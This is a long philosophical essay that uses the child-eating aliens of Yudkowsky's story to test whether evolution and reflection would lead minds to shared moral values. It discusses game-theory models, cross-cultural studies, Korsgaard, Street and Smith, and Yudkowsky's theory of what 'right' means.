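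Constant betrayal is stable too. A lone reciprocator among betrayers gets 0 in the first round and 1 after that, so it never does better than they do. Cooperation can therefore last once it is established, but it may never start. If one reciprocator betrays another by mistake, the two can end up taking turns retaliating, and each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A species that relies on reciprocity therefore needs some way to recover from mistakes.

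Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, studied this problem in societies where individuals decide whether to help a stranger based on the stranger's reputation. In their model, a moral system combines a rule for acting with a rule for judging others. With two possible acts and two possible reputations, there are 16 rules for acting and 65,536 for judging, which makes 1,048,576 systems. They tested these systems in Prisoner's Dilemmas, in games where the best response to betrayal is to cooperate, and in games where each player does best by matching the other.

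In the most stable cooperative systems, members in good standing help others in good standing and refuse to help the rest, and members earn good standing by following this rule. When errors are very rare, the only highly cooperative systems that stay stable in every kind of game are those in which members in bad standing also make amends by cooperating. With the payoffs above, two members in bad standing who both make amends regain good standing at once and earn 6 points each over two rounds. A member who betrays the other instead earns 5 points in the first round and 0 in the second.

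The model assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each individual. It also holds the rule for judging fixed while testing other ways of acting. It can therefore show which systems would last, but not whether they would evolve.

The result fits the Babyeaters surprisingly well. They came to tolerate reasonable mistakes, though that is not quite the same as letting an offender make amends. A system that is stable in every game has to condemn helping the undeserving, in order to keep out members who help everybody. The Babyeaters similarly use one symbol for both "wrong" and "mercy". In the model, "cooperate" just means whichever act benefits the other player. If eating the surplus young benefits the tribe, then eating them is cooperation and sparing them is betrayal, so one of the most stable moral systems in the model could be a Babyeater morality.

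### Minsky's arithmetic and Ruse's Andromeda

Two essays in a 1985 volume on alien intelligence, edited by Edward Regis, treat shared thought and shared morality separately. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that humans and aliens could converse, if both wanted to, because they would think in similar ways. His first reason is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals.

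His second reason is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that almost every search will find them first. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow ran a few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all performed the same operation, a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that aliens would discover our arithmetic, because anything that resembles arithmetic is either identical to it or vastly more complicated.

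"Return what you received" is also very simple, so Minsky's argument gives some reason to expect aliens to think of it. It gives much less reason to expect a particular rule about whose life counts, because "protect every adult", "protect every member of the tribe" and "protect everyone who can talk" are about equally simple but differ on whether to protect Babyeater children. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and expected them to fail for complicated things that can vary in many ways. Species can also understand each other without agreeing, as the human crew understands the Babyeaters well enough to be horrified by them.

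The title of the other essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985) by the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse, asks whether one of our firmest moral rules would hold for creatures with a different evolutionary history. On Ruse's general view of ethics, much could depend on that history. He told the philosopher Tamler Sommers, in *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, that morality is "an invention of the genes rather than of humans". In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, he argued that Darwinism leads to an essential relativism about morality. If a moral sense is an adaptation, its content depends on what helped a species' ancestors. Human rules about sex fit a species with two sexes, long childhoods and lasting attachments, and the Babyeaters don't have two sexes.

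A year later, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson criticized philosophers who treat ethical premises as independent of human evolution, like mathematical propositions. They also imagined an intelligent species that considers cannibalism highly moral, more than twenty years before Yudkowsky's story.

Minsky's example shows why Ruse's relativism doesn't follow from evolution alone. Our ability to count also evolved, yet arithmetic is still true. But Ruse's argument does give reason to doubt that evolution will lead other species to our moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

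### Sixty societies, one species

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) test the cooperative theory of morality on humans. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory to predict that every society will approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

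Curry and colleagues looked for the seven kinds of conduct in ethnographies, the detailed accounts anthropologists write after living with a people. They examined 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, covering 60 societies in six regions of the world. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies and helping family in 47, but dividing disputed resources appeared in only 9. The researchers suspect that many of the gaps reflect missing information about a society.

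The near-unanimity is striking, though the method probably exaggerates it. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to see how such a phrase could count as disapproval. The researchers also recorded whether a society approved of something, but not how strongly. Their impression was that societies ranked the same values differently, with family above the group in some and below it in others. Differences in ranking can matter a great deal, as they do with the Babyeaters, who love their children but put the tribe first.

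Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies, using a computer to count words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Counting words is cruder than reading the texts, since a word can appear often because people quarrel about what it names. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports conduct instead of stated values. In an experiment with real rewards, 101,123 people in 125 countries played a two-player game, and about two-thirds chose to cooperate. People also underestimated how willing others were to cooperate.

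None of this can settle what other species would do. Neighbouring societies may borrow from one another, so two that agree may not be independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and Curry and colleagues chose their 60 societies partly to reduce it. But any sample of human societies will share the same ancestry, brain and long childhood. Similarly, a traveller who surveyed sixty British towns would find everyone driving on the left. The traveller could reasonably conclude that all countries with cars need a rule of the road, but not that they all drive on the left.

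To estimate how often evolution leads to norms like ours, researchers would need several species that had evolved moral codes independently, but they know of only one, humans. Our existence doesn't help with the estimate, because any species that has human-like norms and asks the question will find at least one example, itself, whether such norms are almost inevitable or extremely rare.

### The convergent morality thesis

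A writer in the effective altruism movement defends a broader claim, the convergent morality thesis. It holds that some "non-tiny fraction" of possible minds would want roughly the same things after ideal reflection, and that humans would come to regard those things as good. The thesis doesn't require moral realism, because similar pressures might lead minds to the same values even if there are no moral facts. The writer gives the thesis a probability of about 75 per cent but admits that the figure is not robust.

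Part of the case for convergence is that humans often come to agree through reasoning. The evolutionary part is that social life favors certain rules, whatever a society values. The writer imagines one society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing, because theft gets in the way of making paperclips or staples, but they would still disagree about what to make. Morality might therefore include rules that any society can derive, along with basic values that none can.

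The writer hopes that human morality goes deeper than this, and considers three ways in which human reflection might end. The writer gives a 40 per cent chance that each person ends up with different values, 15 per cent that humans agree with one another but not with aliens, and 45 per cent that agreement extends to some aliens, perhaps those whose moral intuitions also evolved in a social setting. The writer considers the second outcome least likely because it requires human minds to be unusually similar. That seems a weak reason to discount it, since human minds are unusually similar. All humans belong to one young species and have nearly the same brain.

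One commenter objected that agreement among humans might show only that they share some moral assumptions and a method for improving on them. The agreement might even come from conformity, in which case we could infer nothing from it about a society we had never met. Another commenter expected some convergence but thought that people often overstate it.

The writer also suggested that minds with different values might reach a shared aim through a grand bargain. A commenter replied that this is compromise, and that minds which had really converged would have nothing to trade. The reply affects how to interpret the figures, because the gap between 45 and 75 per cent presumably comes from the bargain. The writer was not sure that compromise and convergence can be clearly distinguished.

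Like the paperclip society, the Babyeaters have the rules that make a society work and an aim that those rules don't supply. The convergent morality thesis is only that some fraction of minds would agree, so it could be true even if the Babyeaters are not among them. It therefore doesn't contradict premise 1.

### Whom the rules protect

Reciprocity protects those who will be around later to repay a favour or retaliate. For a child whom the adults are about to eat, w, the chance of meeting again, is zero, so betrayal always benefits the betrayer. A parent might take revenge on the child's behalf, but the tribe punishes parents who try. The convergence argument can thus predict the Babyeaters' honour and fair dealing without predicting that they would protect their young.

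The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study of 60 societies, suggested that hitting someone is a more basic wrong than failing to cooperate, and that even the youngest babies researchers can test respond to it as wrong. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic wrong. In their view, people condemn battery because it is uncooperative. People also approve of punishment and self-defence, and treat harm in some contests as neutral. They also hold that people condemn one form of cooperation only when it obstructs a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. A Babyeater could describe sparing one's own child the same way, as kindness to family at the tribe's expense.

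Neither position gives much reason to expect a cooperative alien species to spare its children. If Curry and colleagues are right, cooperation doesn't produce a separate rule against hurting the helpless. If Bloom is right, humans have an aversion to harm that cooperation doesn't explain, so the need to cooperate is no reason to expect the same aversion in aliens.

Human societies also disagree about whom their shared rules protect. The coding instructions in the 60-society study described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Societies that valued property differed over who could own it and whether people could own one another. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved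 of it. Human protection of children has never been complete either. Many societies have tolerated the killing of some newborns, especially those who were sick or whose families could not feed them. They generally treated it as a grim necessity, whereas the Babyeaters treat the winnowing as an ideal.

A defender of convergence can answer that parental love, at least, should be common, because a species that neglected all its young would die out. The Babyeaters do love their young. But selection favours leaving descendants, which doesn't require saving every child. Human mothers bear few children and each takes great effort, so losing one is a serious setback. It is a smaller setback for a species that bears a hundred children for every survivor. Anyone who expects honest aliens because similar problems lead to similar norms should also expect different problems to often produce different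 norms, including some aliens who place little value on each child's life.

Prosperity might change this. Once famine was no longer a threat, a Babyeater nation that spared its children could soon have many times as many farmers, engineers and soldiers as its neighbours, so competition would favour mercy. Something similar may have helped to widen human moral concern, though Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that inclusive moralities depend on people feeling safe from disease and attack. In the story, however, the Babyeaters have already united into a single society that executes its heretics, so there is no merciful neighbour to outgrow them.

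Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) points out that aliens have little reason to help strangers from other stars, since they aren't kin and a message may take centuries or millennia to arrive, which leaves little hope of a return. Yet the Babyeaters show the human ship more restraint than the payoffs require, which suggests that norms can spread beyond the partners among whom they evolved. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes the Babyeaters might one day extend their norms to protect their children.

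## Would reflection or argument change the Babyeaters' values?

Anyone who hopes that the Babyeaters might one day spare their children is hoping that they could change their minds. Premise 2 is that their central value could survive knowledge and careful reasoning, and premise 3 is that no argument is guaranteed to persuade every mind that understands it. In the second part of the story, it is the Babyeaters who try to persuade the humans with a reasoned case.

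### The Babyeaters' appeal

While the crew argues about whether to attack, the aliens send two megabytes of text, part argument and part poem, urging humans to eat their own children. The Lord Programmer, who runs the translation, says the aliens claim to argue from universal principles rather than from instincts that might differ from star to star.

In his example, Babyeaters have many children and keep very few, so natural selection acts more strongly on them than on humans. If humans did the same, they would evolve faster and survive longer. Evolution and survival are universal, so the argument should convince anyone.

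Some of the biology is sound. Animal breeders predict how much the average of a trait will change in one generation with the equation

R = h² × i × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and i is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, measured in standard deviations. If the adults keep the best 1 per cent of the young, i is about 2.7, and if they keep everyone it is zero. But they have to choose by the trait in question. Adults who simply eat the children they can catch are breeding for speed.

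The Lord Pilot asks whether the aliens have ever tried having thousands of babies instead of hundreds. Keeping 1 in 1,000 would raise the selection intensity, i, to about 3.4, so they would evolve about a quarter faster. The Xenopsychologist says they could easily have that many but haven't. Lady Sensory points out that humans already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, so they may have stronger selection without killing any children. Babyeaters have no sperm or eggs, because two parents build each baby out of crystal, but she wonders whether they could develop an equivalent. The Xenopsychologist, somewhat exasperated, replies that the Babyeaters were eating babies millions of years before they knew what evolution was.

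Anyone who wanted faster evolution would be interested in larger broods or a gentler method. The Babyeaters have not tried larger broods, so faster evolution is probably a justification they found for something they already believed, rather than the reason they eat their children.

A bad motive for offering an argument doesn't make the argument bad. This one fails to move the humans because they don't accept that a species ought to do whatever makes it evolve faster and last longer. They could accept all the biology and still reject that premise. Evolution acts on every species, but this doesn't mean that every species wants more of it. Humans do want to survive, but there are things they wouldn't do to survive.

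Other parts of the appeal start from values closer to human ones. The Babyeaters quote human authorities on sacrifice and loyalty, along with old environmentalist arguments for population control. They also quote Hitler, because they assume that anyone humans put in charge of a country must have been an admired thinker. Except for the Hitler quotation, this is a better approach, since humans do admire sacrifice, though not enough to eat children for it.

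Akon admits that he had thought of writing a similar message to the Babyeaters, perhaps arguing that a species that spares its children will have more engineers. But humans would not start eating children if they learned that it was good for the economy, so this argument would be as much a rationalization as the one about evolution.

The scene is funny, and it is a fair warning to people who think their own moral arguments begin from universal principles. But it is weak evidence for premise 3, because Yudkowsky gave the aliens a poor argument and a better one might have been more persuasive.

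### What an argument needs from a mind

Yudkowsky defended premise 3 directly a few months before he wrote the story. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he considers all the minds describable in a trillion bits or less. There are about two to the trillionth power such minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He infers that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would reject it.

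The number of possible minds isn't enough to show that a claim about all of them is probably false. Every one of those minds can also be specified in fewer than two trillion bits, and that is certain however many there are. Someone who thinks that responding to moral reasons is part of having a mind will say it is just as certain that every mind responds to moral arguments.

His other argument is better. A mind is a physical system, so when it accepts an argument, something physical happens in it. Suppose one of its transistors switches to +3 volts to register agreement. An engineer could build a nearly identical system in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. People who believe in universally compelling arguments have to explain what would stop him. A mind can't read over its own programming and overrule the bad parts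 unless it was built to. Yudkowsky thinks these people imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that does this in every mind.

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), had already found a similar problem in logic. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
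- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. Months later Achilles is still adding premises and has written down about a thousand.

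Achilles cannot persuade the Tortoise, because he can only give it more sentences to agree with, and drawing a conclusion is something a mind has to do itself. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky applies this to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, but it will leave the toddler there unless it also tends to do what it believes is fuzzle. Telling it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. A mind has to begin with some tendencies to infer and act, because argument cannot create them in something that has none, such as a rock.

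A commenter objected that the Tortoise could demand a second tendency to make it follow the first, and so on forever. Yudkowsky replied that such tendencies "don't say things; they do things", so the Tortoise has nothing further to agree to. Another commenter pointed out that having to start somewhere doesn't mean a mind has started in the right place.

Carroll's dialogue shows that an argument can persuade only by drawing on something already in its audience. Babyeaters, unlike rocks, have much that an argument against the winnowing could draw on. They make inferences, love their young, keep faith with strangers, and gave up wars between tribes after learning about evidence. Whether this would be enough to persuade them depends on what Babyeaters are like.

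"Compelling" can also mean either causing a mind to agree or giving it a conclusive reason to agree. The grey man shows that no argument compels every mind in the first sense. Kantians are usually concerned with the second, and an argument can give a conclusive reason even if the grey man rejects it, just as a proof can be valid even if someone is too drunk to follow it. Yudkowsky's reasoning also applies to mathematics and science, as *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) points out, so it can't show that morality is a matter of opinion unless it shows the same about arithmetic.

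Premise 3 is therefore true if "move" means causing a change, but it is less damaging to moral realism than it may seem. The comparison with mathematics is also limited, because a species that got its arithmetic wrong would have a reason to reconsider when its bridges fell down, while the Babyeaters' rejection of mercy did not stop them from developing interstellar travel.

### Coherence and truth

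Philosophers who expect reflection to improve a mind's values often mean that reflection would make those values more coherent. An agent is coherent when its beliefs could all be true together, its preferences don't run in a circle, it is willing to do what its goals require, and its judgements about particular cases fit its general principles. An ideally coherent agent meets all these conditions after working out everything that follows from its beliefs and values.

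Economists define coherence more exactly for preferences. An agent's preferences are coherent if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. If u describes someone who would rather spare children than eat them, then −u describes an agent with exactly the opposite preferences. Both agents are equally coherent, so coherence in this sense gives no reason to prefer sparing children to eating them.

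Coherence also does not guarantee truth. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky imagines drawing four red balls and one white one from a barrel. One person concludes that the next ball will be red with probability 5/7, and another says 2/7. Both can be reasoning correctly from different starting beliefs. The second might be sure, for example, that the barrel began with six red and six white balls, in which case two of the remaining seven are red. Someone could check that belief by counting the balls left in the barrel. A moral realist believes that a coherent mind can be wrong about ethics in the same way, although nobody can check ethics by direct inspection.

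### Caligula and the Babyeater

In a 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in logic, and his aim is horrible but consistent.

Sharon Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a character Derek Parfit invented, a man who cares about pain in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that this man would drop the exception if he were fully rational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. Street disagrees because she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. On her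 view, a coherent Caligula has no reason to stop, though other people still have plenty of reason to stop him.

On Street's view, a coherent Babyeater has reason to eat its children, and humans have reason to prevent it. The Babyeater's values are also less arbitrary than those of Parfit's character, who cannot explain what is special about Tuesdays. A Babyeater can explain why it matters that the child is loved and wants to live, because giving up something worthless would be no sacrifice.

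Street also thinks that such characters need much fuller descriptions before anyone can judge them. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her version of Parfit's character, whose preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. His earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. The post opposes Street and suggests a different interpretation of the case.

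Babyeaters go through a similar change once in their lives. The children run from the winnowing because they don't have adult emotions yet, and the survivors grow up to winnow children themselves. An adult Babyeater could have fully coherent values and still remember having wanted the opposite.

An adult Babyeater might dismiss the memory of its childhood fear, as human adults dismiss their childhood fear of the dentist. But people usually lose that fear by learning what dentists are for, whereas young Babyeaters seem to lose theirs because new emotions arrive. A thoughtful adult Babyeater might wonder whether it had learned anything or merely changed. It could still accept the winnowing. Humans acquire sexual desire by maturing, not by discovering evidence for it, and few conclude that it is a mistake.

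Caligula is a safer example than the Babyeaters of a mind whose values reflection would not change, because he has only one aim and so no other motive that conflicts with it. The Babyeaters have a believable society and more motives, including a love of their children that an argument could appeal to.

### Would fully rational agents agree?

Michael Smith thinks that reflection would make rational agents' desires converge. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that people have a reason to do something if their fully rational selves would want them to do it. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith holds that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would not, he thinks, the moral reasons people take themselves to be discussing do not exist.

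Smith's evidence is the way people argue. They offer one another reasons and expect to make progress, and they have made a lot of it on some questions, such as slavery. He suspects that many disagreements persist because people defer to some authority or refuse to reflect.

People unify their desires by looking for a more general desire that makes sense of the particular ones. A Babyeater mother wants each of her children to live, and she also wants to eat nearly all of them. She could adopt the general desire that children live, and treat her desire to eat them as a mistake. Or she could adopt the general desire to give up what she loves for the tribe, which makes sense of both desires. The second arguably unifies her desires better, because she keeps both.

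This is one form of the usual reply to Smith, that the values agents reach through reflection depend on the values they start with. David Sobel makes this argument in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999). Smith can answer that nobody will know whether rational agents agree until they have reflected. That is fair, but it leaves convergence as only a hope, and there is less reason to hope for it between Babyeaters and humans than among humans, who start with much more similar values.

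Even humans may not come to share the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people in a technologically advanced society would come to hold the correct moral views and act on them. People with different ultimate aims often agree today because they need the same things, such as health and wealth. With far more power, they could pursue their separate aims and find that they had never really agreed. People might also learn the moral truth, if there is one, and not care enough to follow it. If there isn't one, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

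Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humans and their descendants would bring about something close to the best possible future, which is a high standard. People might fall short of it because they disagree about how many people there should be, even if they all agree that nobody should eat a talking child. Their essay weakens the case for expecting reflection to settle everything, but it gives much less reason to think that the Babyeaters would keep the winnowing after reflection.

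### Korsgaard and the pleading child

Christine Korsgaard's argument depends less on what an agent happens to want. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows:

1. A reflective creature can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so it needs reasons.
2. It gets reasons from the ways in which it values itself, for example as a parent or a friend.
3. It needs these roles only because it is a reflective creature, so it must also value itself as one. She calls this valuing one's own humanity.
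4. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so it must value the humanity of others too.

"Humanity" here means the ability to reflect and act on reasons, so a Babyeater has it, and so does a child old enough to object to being eaten. Korsgaard imagines someone tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did the same to him. The tormentor can ignore the question, but he can't hear it as mere noise, because he understands the words and, in understanding them, recognizes a reason to stop. The winnowing repeats this scene almost exactly, because the children plead in flickering lights, a language their parents understand.

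Most critics attack the fourth step. A chess player who understands why an opponent is threatening her queen doesn't acquire a reason to help. Similarly, a Babyeater could understand the child's reason for wanting to live without adopting it. Gibbard's Caligula raises the same difficulty, because he could value his own humanity and treat everyone else's as something to use. A Babyeater might even agree that the child's plea counts for something, and say that this is why the winnowing is hard and why a parent who goes through with it deserves honour.

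David Enoch makes a different objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). If being an agent requires valuing others, a Babyeater could instead be a "shmagent", which plans and acts much as an agent does but without that commitment. Korsgaard's defenders reply that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. They may be right, but a Babyeater could accept that it is an agent and still reject step 4.

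Philosophers call this kind of theory constitutivism, because it tries to derive moral norms from what action necessarily involves. In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Ryan Davis examines a version that requires people not to interfere with others' use of their rational capacities and to help others have those capacities. He argues that not interfering matters more.

The order matters in a famine. Ancestral Babyeaters could have defended eating some children as a way to let others grow up to be rational adults. If not interfering comes first, there is at least a presumption against this defence, and it no longer applies anyway once famine stops being a threat. A sound constitutivist argument would therefore contradict premise 2, at least for perfectly rational Babyeaters, though actual Babyeaters might remain imperfectly rational for a very long time.

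### A gap in their morality

One reader of the story thought a quirk of the Babyeaters' history and culture had left significant gaps in their morality, and that these gaps would disappear with enough time. The reader also expected aliens who didn't care about morality at all to be much harder to talk to. Another reader replied that humans and Babyeaters agree about cooperation and reasonable mistakes but show no sign of ever agreeing about eating babies.

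A moral code has a gap if its principles already cover a case but nobody has applied them to it. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned slaves. His critics could quote him to argue against slavery, without appealing to a principle he didn't already hold.

Critics could appeal to the Babyeaters' own notion of a reasonable mistake. If it is wrong to kill adults who reason badly because they lack information, it seems worse to kill children, who have had less time to learn. But a Babyeater could answer that the winnowing isn't a punishment and that nobody thinks the children have done wrong. Appealing to the parents' love would work no better, because the Babyeater code already mentions that love and tells parents to overcome it, so the Babyeaters have considered this exception and rejected it.

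The reader could also be right if the Babyeaters could give up the winnowing and keep their honour, friendship and loyalty. Human religions have survived changes this large. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, rabbinic Judaism replaced animal sacrifice with prayer and study. But the worshippers stopped sacrificing because they had lost the Temple, not because an argument had persuaded them to stop, and some traditional prayers still ask for the sacrifices to return.

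The Superhappies offer the Babyeaters a replacement of this sort. They propose to change the children so that they become sentient only after the hunt. The children would still run, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they would not suffer. The Babyeaters would keep eating their children, and in return humans and Superhappies would start producing extra infants and eating most of them before they became sentient.

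The negotiations fail. If the Babyeaters valued only the eating, they would have lost little by accepting the offer, so they probably care that the child is a real person whom the parent loves. This fits their texts about sacrifice. But the story doesn't report what they said, and the Superhappies were ready to impose the change by force. The Babyeaters' refusal to let strangers redesign their children is unlikely to be the result of long reflection.

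### How free is a Babyeater to reflect?

The story's best evidence for premise 2 is still that the Babyeaters kept the winnowing after scarcity ended, even with centuries of peace in which to think about it. How much this counts for depends on how freely they could think. In a society that executes its heretics, unanimity is weak evidence of what people really believe, because dissenters have good reason to stay silent.

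A lone parent who doubted the winnowing would risk death, but ten thousand who doubted it together might be safe, because the others would probably see their doubt as a reasonable mistake. A reform movement would need to be large before anyone could safely join it, so private doubts could be common without appearing in the archive. Such doubts may also be rare. If the tribes killed merciful parents for long enough, they may have bred out much of the inherited tendency to mercy, and even Babyeaters who could speak freely would then sincerely defend the winnowing.

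The children's protests and the parents' love give the Babyeaters reasons to reconsider, but every parent already knows about both. The Ship's Engineer, who has been reading Babyeater research on their brains, reports a fact that might be new to them. A child's brain is a nugget of hard crystal that resists digestion, so it keeps working in the parent's stomach for about a month, and the child is probably in great pain. Babyeater scientists presumably know enough to work this out, but ordinary parents may never have thought about it.

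After the Confessor answers Lady Sensory's hope of convincing the aliens, the Xenopsychologist adds that persuading them might not be a good idea even if it were possible, because Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness. If they came to believe they had done something so terrible, they would hunt down and exterminate themselves. She doesn't rule out persuasion, but she identifies a strong motive for resisting it, since any adult who accepted the argument would also have to accept a death sentence. Babyeaters would probably have to learn to forgive before they could consider the question fairly.

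## Yudkowsky's account of what moral words mean

Yudkowsky thinks the Babyeaters have no opinion about what is good, rather than a mistaken opinion that no argument would change, because the word that the translation program renders as "good" means something else. In the LessWrong thread *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he blamed the program for the apparent dispute and wrote, "Morality is about how to save babies, not eat them." Once the two species got past the bad translation, he argued, they would agree about which acts are moral and which are "babyeating". They would also agree that humans care about the first and Babyeaters about the second.

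The claim comes from a theory of moral language that Yudkowsky published in instalments in the summer of 2008, about six months before the story, and it is hard to judge without that theory. Several people in the thread thought he was playing with words.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is the easiest introduction to the theory. It describes a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though none of its members can explain what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a great leader, Biko, declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built more like it. Over some centuries, educated pebble-sorters came to reject heaps of 91, and all of those heaps were scattered, including Biko's original, made from 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries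 fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even his own side reluctantly gave in.

Yudkowsky leaves readers to notice that the correct heaps are the prime numbers. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's argument worked because 1,957 is 19 × 103. One early commenter followed the whole story but didn't notice the primes until someone else mentioned them. Another complained that a species with computers would surely have found the pattern.

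The pebble-sorters are asking a definite question, although they can't state it. They can therefore be wrong for centuries, change their minds for good reasons, and make real progress. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, conclude from the history of changing opinions that nothing makes 91 incorrect. They are mistaken, because 91 is divisible by 7 whatever anyone thinks.

A human who works out the pebble-sorters' rule will know which heaps are correct but feel no urge to build one, even though the human hasn't overlooked anything about pebbles. The pebble-sorters' word for "right" means something like "prime", and there is a right answer about which numbers are prime. A reader of the parable thought it showed that the Heap Relativists were right after all, because there is obviously no right way to sort pebbles. That is true in the human sense of "right", but the pebble-sorters'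 word doesn't have that sense.

Yudkowsky thinks humans use "right" the way the pebble-sorters use "correct", except that the human standard is far more complicated than primality.

### A standard that stays put

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from an ordinary chain of reasons. A train is heading towards a child on the tracks. Someone should press a button because it pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops the train and saves the child. Each step is right because it leads to the next. If someone asks why the child should live, one could answer that the child may grow up to be a useful trading partner, but that answer needs a reason too. Eventually the chain reaches things people value for their own sake, such as survival, happiness, fairness and control over their own lives.

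Yudkowsky proposes that "right" stands for this whole standard. Spelling it out would take an enormous sentence, which nobody could write because people use the standard without being able to inspect it. He also includes in the standard the arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them, so a person's present moral opinions only approximate what is right and can be wrong.

A little notation helps to show what he means by calling the standard fixed. Let S(a, x) be the verdict that agent a's standard gives on act x. Some words need both gaps filled. Whether someone is sexy, for example, usually depends on who is looking. Yudkowsky says that "right" has only one gap:

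right(x) = S(human, x)

Suppose someone secretly gives Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. S(Yudkowsky after the pill, murder) is favourable, but right(murder) is not, because the pill changes him but not the standard. He might kill someone, but something other than morality would be directing him. The label "human" in the formula only identifies which standard he is talking about. The standard is about whether anyone died and whether people are happy, and includes nothing about what humans happen to want.

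Such a property doesn't have to be an extra ingredient of the world. Yudkowsky imagines a brain that automatically sees every group of objects in terms of the remainder after division by 5, so that 17 objects look "2-ish". No part of the 17 objects is a number 2, but it is still true that their remainder is 2 and false that it is 3.

He returned to this in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), which opens with a scene from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*. Death challenges his granddaughter to grind the universe to powder and find one atom of justice. Yudkowsky would have her reply that if a table holds one heap of 2 apples and another of 3, grinding it up won't turn up a 6 either, yet the product of the two numbers is 6. He adds a version of an argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Most people don't believe that torture would become good if God commanded it, or if someone altered the writing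 on a cosmic stone tablet or changed any other physical thing. Yudkowsky infers that moral truths are logical, like truths about numbers. The argument counts against a morality that someone could rewrite, but it counts less against rival theories that also rule this out, including the traditional realist view that moral truths are necessary and bind everyone.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the theory this way: "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky answered in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) with two calculators. The first is designed to calculate 2 + 3, and it can get the answer wrong. The second is designed to calculate what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so whatever it displays is correct, even 17. He thought Ord's summary made people resemble the second calculator, so that anything they came to want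 would be right because they wanted it.

Ord then asked where a person's fixed question comes from. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's equally if she heard certain arguments, after which her values would never change again. He asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it begins with her own pleasure but includes her openness to those arguments, so "should" refers to what she would value after hearing them, which is everyone's pleasure. Ord's summary gives the same answer for Mary, but the two differ over what counts as a legitimate change. For Yudkowsky, learning a fact may improve a person's values, while swallowing a drug normally would not, and he admits that drawing this line is itself a moral judgement.

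The Babyeaters can use their own standard in the same way. A Babyeater could be wrong about what its standard requires because it miscounted the children or mistook a local custom for a general rule. It could also say sincerely that eating children would still be "good" if a pill made every Babyeater merciful.

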